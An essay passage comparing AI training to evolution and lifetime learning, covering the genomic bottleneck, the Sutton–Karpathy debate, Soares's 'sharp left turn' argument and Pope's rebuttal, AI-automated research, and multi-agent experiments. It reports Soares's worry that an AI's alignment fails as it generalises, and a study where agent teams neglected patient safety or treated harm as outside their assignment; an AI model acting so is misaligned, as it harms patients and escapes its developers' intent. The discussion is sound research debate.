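| Training as evolution | The training run | What a model works out in use | Models start to learn faster in use than training can improve them |
| Training as a lifetime | Researchers' search for designs and methods | The training run | Researchers find a much better way to train |
| Pretraining as a mixture | Part of pretraining | The rest of pretraining, then later training and use | Either of these |

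The case for treating training as evolution starts from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. If a user lists ten invented words with their meanings, the model can use them for the rest of the conversation. This ability arose in pretraining, without anyone programming it, because noticing a pattern early in a document helps to predict the rest. Gradient descent has therefore produced a system that can itself learn, as natural selection did.

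The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, prefers to compare training to learning within a lifetime. He compares the genome to the code that programmers write to train and run a network, and an adult to the trained network. Evolution then corresponds to researchers' sometimes automated search for good designs and settings. The best reason for this mapping is that training and lifetime learning both adjust the strengths of connections in a network, whereas natural selection changes genes.

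The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks training corresponds to both evolution and learning within a lifetime. An animal's abilities come partly from its genes, which reflect its ancestors' successes and failures, and partly from its own experience. An artificial network usually starts from random weights, so all its abilities have to come from training. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) suggests that supervised learning, or training on examples with the right answers attached, could just as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

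### How much a genome can hold

Zador calculated how much of a brain's wiring the genome could specify. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or about three-quarters of a gigabyte. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. To record which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore need:

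10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if the genome held nothing else and the list omitted the strength of each connection. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Very small animals don't face it. A nematode worm with 302 neurons has a genome of about 200 million bits, and a table of every possible connection between its neurons would take only about 91,000 bits.

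In larger animals, then, genes must hold rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A rule as short as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. The rules in real genomes must be much richer, because many animals can do complicated things with almost no practice. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

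In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), including Zador, tested whether a compact set of rules could produce a capable network. They used a large network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a "genome" network with about 2,000. Given the labels of two artificial neurons in the large network, the genome network returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the genome network to the result, rebuilt the large network from the genome network, and repeated the cycle. Eventually a newly built large network recognised 94% of unfamiliar digits before any training of its own, compared with 10% for guessing and about 98% after full training.

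The genome network gave the large network a head start but didn't make it better at learning. On a harder task with colour photographs, networks built this way began at 76% accuracy and then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. A genome network trained on digits slowed learning to recognise clothes, although one trained on photographs helped with house numbers. The experiment also compressed the digit network only about 300-fold, and used gradient descent for both the "evolution" and the "learning". It shows that a small genome can supply real skills, but is little evidence of how natural selection found one.

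AI developers face no such bottleneck. They can pass on everything a network has learned by copying its weights exactly, whereas children don't inherit their parents' memories. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the previous step left, and reinforcement learning starts from the complete pretrained network.

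### Squirrels and ghosts

A researcher's choice of mapping also affects what they try to build. Richard Sutton, who takes the squirrel as his model, wants AI to learn as animals do, from its own experience throughout its life. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described intelligence as using a stream of sensations, actions and rewards to find actions that bring more reward. He argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also argued that, once in use, the model gets no signal about whether it said the right thing, so it can't learn from what follows.

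Patel objected that children learn a lot by imitation, and that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton replied that imitation is a small addition to the trial and error that we share with other animals, and that schooling is too unusual in nature to base a theory on. But even if the addition is small, trial and error may not be enough without it. The explorers Burke and Wills were presumably as good at trial and error as anyone else, and they died in the Australian interior.

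A few days later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) that he doubts animals learn from experience nearly as much as Sutton supposes. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do this if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does. Karpathy concludes that evolution provides a powerful starting point, and that most animal learning only fine-tunes it. Developers aren't going to rerun evolution, but they can get a starting point by training a network to imitate documents from the internet. "Pretraining is our crappy evolution," he wrote. He called the resulting models "ghosts" because they are imperfect replicas of the people who wrote the documents and arose quite differently from animals.

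Patel questioned this comparison when he interviewed Karpathy that October, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that the genome is far too small to hold a brain's connections, so evolution seems to give us a way of acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that evolution involves some dramatic compression. But he said pretraining does two separate things, filling the network with facts and building the machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving. He suspects the facts hold models back by making them rely too much on what they remember, and he would like to remove many of those facts and keep only a "cognitive core".

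The zebra is a good reason to doubt that a squirrel's mind comes mainly from experience. Karpathy's comparison also describes the purpose of pretraining well, since pretraining and evolution both provide a starting point for later learning. It is less accurate about what each passes on. A model that kept its cognitive core and lost most of its facts would be closer to a newborn animal than today's models are.

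Pretraining loses information between the data and the weights. Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each word fragment in its training data. While in use, it holds about 320 kilobytes for each fragment of a prompt, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what is in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and what is in the prompt to working memory.

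### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, described the sharp left turn in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team's AI will eventually generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without being trained for its most impressive feats. His precedent is human evolution, which never selected for skill in rocket engineering but still produced people who landed on the Moon. Measures of what animals can do, such as flight speed, altitude and carrying capacity, began to rise sharply once humans used machines.

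Soares also expects the AI's alignment, the degree to which it pursues what its developers want, to fail at the same time. He thinks training pushes a system towards general competence, because the same ways of reasoning accurately help with many different tasks, but that nothing pushes it as strongly towards the developers' goals. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than a wish to spread their genes. Once their descendants understood reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them satisfy sexual desire without having children.

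This argument depends on treating training as the equivalent of evolution. In both, a slow outer process builds a thinker, whose own reasoning then takes it much further than the outer process had. The AI doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen. Soares points out that humans far surpassed other animals without being able to rewrite their own brains.

It is hard to say what evidence would count against this view. Soares accepts that it has an "inconvenient property", because he believes most of the evidence that could have warned people is already available, so those who remain unconvinced may stay that way until it is too late. He said he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp turn, though he could not specify them in advance. The mathematical ability AI reached in 2026 looks like a candidate for such a threshold, since it came through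 a series of models that each improved on the last. But Soares could reasonably reply that the ability to prove theorems is different from the ability to reshape the world.

### Pope's rebuttal

The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Like Christiano, he thinks that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks, but he locates that cause in how evolution wastes what animals learn:

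1. Every animal learns during its life, through an enormous number of small changes to its brain.
2. Nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Its offspring inherit only genes, which natural selection changes very slightly in each generation.
3. Culture allowed humans to pass on some of what they had learned.
4. Brains learn so much faster than species evolve that saving even a tiny fraction of this learning sped up progress enormously.
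5. AI developers don't discard a network's learning after every small change to its design, so there is no comparable waste for a future AI to eliminate.

Pope gives rough numbers for the fourth step. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.26 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it still advances over 100,000 times as fast as the genes. He made up the fraction for illustration, and an update to a brain isn't really comparable to a change in a species' genes. But even if the fraction were a hundred times smaller, culture would still advance over 1,000 times as fast.

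On this account, human brains improved fairly smoothly, but the improvements mattered little until culture let knowledge build up. Pope argues that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to give the inner learner around a billion times as much computation as the outer process and then keep deleting what it learned, which no sensible developer would do. Companies instead spend most of their computation on one large training run and use small models to choose its settings. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

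Pretraining differs from evolution in another way that supports Pope's argument. Llama 3 first learned from passages of about 8,000 word fragments. If reading one passage counts as a lifetime of in-context learning, that lifetime lasts about 8,000 steps before the weights change, compared with 1.26 billion steps in Pope's human example.

Developers do throw away some learning, because they often train a new model from random weights. Pope answers that reusing the old models wouldn't help much, because each new model uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the latest (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on).

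Pope rejects Soares's point about condoms for a related reason. Soares treats modern humans as if evolution had trained them in one environment and then released them into another. Pope treats each lifetime as a training run, so a person who grows up today is a new run on new data. Someone who grows up with ice cream and contraception unsurprisingly forms different habits from someone who grew up without them, and this doesn't show that a single trained system will abandon its goals when its surroundings change.

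Pope's explanation of the human jump is strong, and it fits the evidence that culture caused most of the jump. His conclusion that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn goes further. It requires that we have identified the whole cause and that AI has nothing similar, and his critics dispute both.

### Two replies

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Pope later in 2023. He accepted that culture explains much of the human jump, but he didn't think this made the human case irrelevant. In his view, abilities can leap whenever a system gets past whatever was limiting it, and AI may have its own limits. Pope himself had said that AI might take off quickly by doing AI research or by deliberately gathering new data to learn from. Mowshowitz thought either could leave people with much the same problem as a sharp left turn.

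Pope didn't claim to have ruled out rapid progress, though the objection is fair against anyone who reads him that way. He argued that the size and speed of such gains depend on their causes. The leap in our ancestors was so large because nearly everything that animals learned had been going to waste, and removing a different bottleneck might produce a much smaller gain.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope left out most of what makes knowledge grow. Pope concentrated on how ideas pass from one mind to another, which language models already handle well. Byrnes argues that knowledge also grows through selection, which keeps good ideas and discards bad ones, and open-ended accumulation, which lets people keep building on the ideas that survive. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing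 more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell which of their ideas make sense.

When Byrnes wrote, he thought publicly available models couldn't do this to any significant degree. A person who notices a mistake can correct a belief permanently, whereas a model's correction lasted only until the conversation ended. AI could select ideas reliably in mathematics because software can check a formal proof, but no software can check a legal strategy or a business plan. He expected a future advance to provide all three ingredients in every field, probably over a couple of years and not in a single training run.

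The results since then fit his account fairly well, because AI has made its most spectacular discoveries in mathematics. These discoveries don't yet show that AI can make similar progress where it has to rely on its own judgement.

Byrnes also proposes replacing the evolutionary analogy with one in which training corresponds to a lifetime. In it, a minor goddess, Ev, designs human beings and wants them to leave as many descendants as possible. She gives them brains that can learn and drives such as hunger, pain and a taste for sugar, and tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago. They behave as she hoped, so she leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are using contraception, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them. Their brains have hardly changed, but they have created a world in which Ev never tested them.

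The story preserves part of Soares's argument against Pope's objection, because it doesn't require treating gradient descent as natural selection. It also answers Vinding's point that the step from no technology to some can happen only once, because Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

But how sharp the turn looks depends on how often Ev checks. If she had visited every ten years, she would have seen little change for most of that time, and could have stepped in when the first contraceptives appeared. Byrnes accepts that human supervision makes a big difference to the comparison. Developers can inspect an AI every day, so his story is most worrying if AI systems start changing their circumstances faster than people can follow.

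### AI that does AI research

Pope's first route to a fast takeoff, AI research done by AI, doesn't depend on any resemblance to human evolution. Our ancestors couldn't redesign their own brains, but AI systems already help design their successors, and researchers can measure how much they help.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

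| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer ones nearly tripled. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

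In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations and fixed infrastructure, and did little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company also had much more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

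The formula from Yudkowsky's reactor example also shows why the share of work that AI can do may matter more as it approaches 100%. If AI does a share f of the work in no time, and people take as long as before over the rest, research goes

1/(1 − f)

times as fast. Raising f from 50% to 60% takes the speed from 2 to 2.5 times the original. Raising it from 90% to 95% takes it from 10 to 20. A steady rise in automation could therefore produce a late and fairly sudden acceleration. We can't simply put OpenAI's 46% into the formula, because it is a success rate on particular kinds of task and not a share of everything researchers do.

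Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects f to stay well below 100%. He argues that AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that the hard-to-define work between tasks will remain with people and slow the whole process. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. They release products somewhat faster, but it isn't clear that users have benefited much. He also warns that scientists can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, for instance because everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

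There is some evidence of a larger effect at Anthropic. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a LessWrong post by invertedpassion (2026), cites an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the rate of progress in Anthropic's AI research had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. The post adds that Anthropic kept much of the data out of the published report, and that a company about to sell shares benefits from appearing to accelerate.

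A doubling is significant, and Narayanan's example of software companies doesn't rule it out, because AI research may be easier to speed up than the things software users care about. But a doubling is still compatible with his view that people will remain the bottleneck. If people kept a tenth of the work, the formula would limit research to ten times its current speed, and shortages of chips for experiments might lower that limit.

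Even a tenfold acceleration wouldn't confirm the sharp left turn as Soares described it. He predicted that a single system would start to generalise far beyond its training, whereas automated research would produce a series of better systems, each of which developers could test before using it to build the next. For that reason, Pope considers this kind of takeoff easier to manage. His optimism depends on developers taking the time to run those tests, and that will be harder if new models arrive ten times as often.

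### Learning after pretraining

Pope and Soares made their arguments when developers used most of their training compute for pretraining. Reinforcement learning now has a much larger role, and it fits the view of training as a lifetime better than pretraining does, because the system learns from the results of its own actions. invertedpassion describes an industry that sells AI companies thousands of simulated workplaces, in which human experts have defined the tasks and the standards for success. The designers of these workplaces play part of evolution's role, because they decide what the system is rewarded for.

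Reinforcement learning also brings back some of evolution's wastefulness. An agent may work for hours on a task and get a single score at the end. Training then makes the whole sequence of actions slightly more or less likely, and much of what the agent learned during the task has no lasting effect. This is still far less wasteful than natural selection, because the same network continues to the next task, and developers can train it on written records of its best attempts. But the claim that AI training loses almost nothing worth saving was more accurate in 2023 than it is now.

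Learning during use is harder to place in the training-as-evolution mapping. Many agents now keep notes in files that they read at the start of the next session, which Karpathy describes as learning that uses text instead of weights. These notes let some of what an agent learns survive the end of each "lifetime", which is a small version of the change that Pope credits with the human jump. Their effect is limited because a model has to reread them every session and can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

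Sutton wants systems to go further and put what they learn into their weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what a network already knew. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called this problem "totally curable". If he is right, training and use will no longer be separate stages, and training as a lifetime will be the best of the three mappings. It will still miss an important difference that Sutton points out, which is that every child has to start learning from the beginning, while an AI could learn something once and then be copied.

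We can roughly estimate how much a model would gain by keeping everything it learned in use. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much computation to run a model as to train it, and that both kinds of computation could teach the model equally well. The model would then have 11 times as much learning to draw on, which is about as much as developers have recently gained each year from larger training runs and better methods combined. That would be a big step if it came all at once, but far less than the factor of 100,000 in Pope's example. For a jump that large, each unit of computation would have to teach the model thousands of times more in use than in training.

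## Societies of agents and the social origin of human intelligence

Some researchers expect AGI to come from large numbers of AI agents that compete, cooperate and divide up work, rather than from a single model that keeps everything it learns during use. They argue that human intelligence grew out of life in groups, so machine intelligence will too.

This could mean that group life favoured cleverer individuals, or that the group itself became the intelligent thing. The best-known biological evidence concerns individuals.

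### Group size and the primate brain

According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains mainly to manage their relationships with one another. A monkey in a troop has to keep track of allies, rivals and rank, while every other member does the same. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar doubted that finding food alone could justify the energy a large brain uses, because even primates that live on leaves have large brains compared with other mammals.

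Dunbar (1992), in *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*, tested the idea by comparing species. His main measure was the neocortex ratio, the volume of the neocortex divided by that of the rest of the brain. If the neocortex takes up 75 of a brain's 100 cubic centimetres, the ratio is 3. He reported that species with a relatively larger neocortex lived in larger groups, while ecological variables showed no such pattern. He suggested that the number of neurons in the neocortex limits how many relationships an animal can monitor, and that a group that exceeds this limit becomes unstable and splits. He thought the strain came mainly from relationships within close grooming cliques, not from the total number of pairs in the group, which rises from 10 for five animals to 1,225 for fifty.

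In a later review, *The Social Brain Hypothesis*, Dunbar (1998) found that neither the share of fruit in the diet, the size of the animals' range nor the difficulty of extracting food predicted the neocortex ratio. He also cited a study in which the hippocampus, which is important for spatial memory, varied with range size instead of group size. That makes sense if different parts of the brain evolved for different jobs. However, one of his main analyses covered only 24 species, and he kept using the neocortex ratio because it predicted group size best, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it is.

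### Diet as a rival explanation

DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, compared a larger sample of over 140 species and reached a different result. After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that she had noticed a conflict between two earlier studies, both presented as support for the social brain hypothesis. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species whose groups contain several males and several females.

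Fruit could matter because it supplies more energy than leaves, or because it is hard to find, since it ripens at different times in different places. Dunbar had already argued in 1998 that a rich diet makes a large brain possible but doesn't explain why one would evolve. That answers the energy explanation, but not the suggestion that finding fruit takes intelligence.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, used a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Across 128 primate species, those with more complex social lives tended to have larger brains, and leaf-eating species tended to have smaller ones, perhaps because leaves take a lot of energy to digest. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31% of the variation in brain size left after accounting for body mass. Since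 body mass explains about 80% of the total variation, these three factors explain only about 6% of it (0.31 × 20%).

Shultz and Dunbar (2022) reviewed 44 studies in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* and replied that the two sides had been measuring different things. Social measures were associated with the neocortex ratio in all six studies that compared them, but with brain size relative to body size in only seven of 15. Diet was more closely related to relative brain size. This explains much of the disagreement, though Dunbar himself proposed the hypothesis. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because large groups may have favoured a larger neocortex, or a neocortex that grew for other reasons may have made large groups possible.

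Social life therefore probably contributed to primate intelligence, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause.

### Opponents as a source of new problems

The AI proposal closest to this biology came from DeepMind. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) start from what they call the "problem problem": an agent can become only as clever as its tasks require, and researchers can't keep designing harder tasks by hand indefinitely. For example, someone playing alone on a Go board and trying to surround as much territory as possible soon discovers that they should place stones all along the edge, and then has nothing left to learn. Playing against opponents on the same board has occupied people for thousands of years.

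Each player's improvement gives the other a new problem to solve, and Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. Cooperation can produce one too. Herders who share a pasture may overgraze it, so they agree to punish offenders. Then they have to decide who will take on the burden of punishing, and later who will watch the people they appoint to punish.

Competition has worked very well in games. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), OpenAI researchers had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek, with no reward for using tools. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them.

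But an autocurriculum can also repeat the same cycle. A program that learns only to beat its latest opponent at rock-paper-scissors will switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting any better. Developers reduce this risk by making programs play against many of their older versions. Leibo and colleagues think long cultural memory reduced the same risk for humans. They needed an explanation like this because other animals also compete and cooperate, so autocurricula alone can't explain why only humans accumulated so many innovations.

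Language models got around the problem problem in another way, by training on human writing, which contains an enormous range of problems that people had already posed. Autocurricula may matter more once models have learned most of what they can from that writing.

### Groups as the intelligent unit

In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who worked on the random-code replicators, argues that intelligence grows by combining simpler parts. He treats intelligence as the ability to predict and influence one's own future. Other minds are among the hardest things to predict, so as some individuals get better at prediction, the rest need to improve too.

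Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) apply this view to AGI in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of a single mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thought rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy. They expect AI to continue this sequence through billions of people working with even more AI agents.

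Their use of primate evolution is weak. They cite only Dunbar's 1998 review for the claim that primate intelligence scaled with group size and "not habitat difficulty", and later studies of diet have put that claim in doubt. The social brain hypothesis also says that individual brains grew because of group life, so if it is right, this leap did upgrade individual brains.

Their argument from culture is much stronger, because most of the growth in human power came from accumulated knowledge. But knowledge that a society produces doesn't have to stay spread across that society. Evans and colleagues describe a language model's parameters as a compressed record of human communication, and a single model can contain such a record.

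### Debates inside a single model

As evidence that reasoning is social, they cite a study by an overlapping team, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which examined the reasoning that models wrote out on 8,262 problems. It compared DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason with reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. At similar lengths, R1's text was about 35 percentage points more likely to include a question followed by its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a shift to another point of view. It also contained more disagreement, such as "Wait, that's not a word."

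Two experiments suggest that this style helps to cause better reasoning:

- In a smaller model derived from R1, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%.
- They rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, and it began to write more questions and disagreements. A copy that had first trained on conversations learned faster than one that had trained on monologues, with 38% accuracy against 28% after 40 steps. The model with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the first.

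Calling this a "society" goes further than these results support. Another AI model identified the separate voices in the text. The researchers tested that model on transcripts of human debates with the names removed, and it assigned words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. This shows that it can tell real speakers apart, but not that a model's reasoning contains real speakers. A person working alone may also write "wait, that can't be right" in a notebook while checking their own work. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text comes from a simulated group or from one mind simulating a discussion.

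Either way, the finding doesn't favour many agents over one large model. If a single model can get the benefits of debate by writing both sides, developers have less need for a separate agent to write each side.

### What teams of agents have achieved

The most impressive result for large teams is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, which equals about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent.

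*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes these agents as working in concert, but having many agents can help even if they don't communicate. If each of 10,000 agents had an independent 0.03% chance of finding the solution, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95% (1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). To find out how much the teamwork mattered, OpenAI would have to give the same amount of computation to agents that couldn't communicate.

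Paliskara and colleagues studied a less cooperative situation, in which several people want different things from a shared resource. They compared a single coordinating agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could send messages. The three settings involved researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers who had to get their changes into a software release before a deadline, and urgent patients who needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.

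| Setting and measure | Model | One coordinator | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of best possible value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
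| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

Larger teams often left the work undone. When the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Communication didn't always help. In the clinic cases that were run both with and without messaging, Opus 5 agents succeeded 70% of the time when they could message one another and 81% when they couldn't.

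Teams can also be less safe when all their members have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average would be at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

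A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, so more capable models weren't consistently better or worse in teams.

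Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as outside their assignment. Psychologists have long observed similar behavior in human bystanders.

Better organisation fixed many of these problems. The sepsis teams matched the single agent's safety when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one member was responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it. Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. At the clinic, clearer rules about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

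These results support Evans and colleagues' recommendation that developers put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They give less support to the idea that intelligence emerges from interaction, because interaction without well-designed rules usually made results worse. But the tasks were much smaller than the Navier–Stokes problem, and one agent could handle them, so the teams had to coordinate without much to gain from extra workers.

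### Whether copies of one model form a society

Members of a primate group have different genes, experiences and interests. A team of AI agents often consists of copies of one model with different instructions, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose n agents each estimate a number, their errors have variance σ², and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average is

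σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If agents' errors are independent, averaging the answers of 100 agents reduces the error variance to 1% of a single agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it only to 50.5%, and even 10,000 agents can't get it below 50%. Developers can lower the correlation by combining different models or giving agents different information, but not by adding more copies.

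Copies can still cooperate well. The cells of an animal's body are nearly identical genetically, and they divide up work far more effectively than a troop of monkeys does. A team of copies with one goal may resemble a body more than a society. If so, it lacks the rivalry and shifting alliances that supposedly made primates cleverer. Paliskara and colleagues' agents did have conflicting goals, but their weights stayed fixed, so social difficulty could not make them more intelligent. Experiments like these test what a group can do with the intelligence its members already have. To test whether social life creates intelligence, researchers have to train the agents on the results of their interactions, as in the hide-and-seek experiment.

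Another difference is agency, which Solé and colleagues define in their work on the space of possible minds as how much a system's own choices affect its continued existence. An animal that chooses badly may die, whereas people can copy, pause or restart an AI system whatever it does. Solé and colleagues therefore place present AI systems high in computational complexity but low in agency. These placements are judgements, since the axes have no units, but the contrast is real, because social mistakes had consequences for our ancestors that they don't have for a copy of a model.

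People could supply the differences and personal stakes that copies lack. Solé and colleagues distinguish three ways of combining people with AI. In an instrumental hybrid, a person directs a simple tool, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. In a cooperative hybrid, a person works with a capable system, such as a language model, for as long as their goals overlap. In an integrated hybrid, the person and the AI share perception and decision-making, as they might with a future brain implant. Close integration can correct mistakes quickly if the person stays in control, but it can amplify delusions if they don't, for example when they are isolated and attached to a chatbot that always agrees with them.

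Solé and colleagues think such combinations might eventually become a new kind of individual, as single cells once combined into animals. That would require ways to suppress conflict between the parts and to pass on what the combination has gained as a whole. Today's pairings of people and chatbots have little of either. For example, a successful pair doesn't produce new pairs that inherit what made it work.
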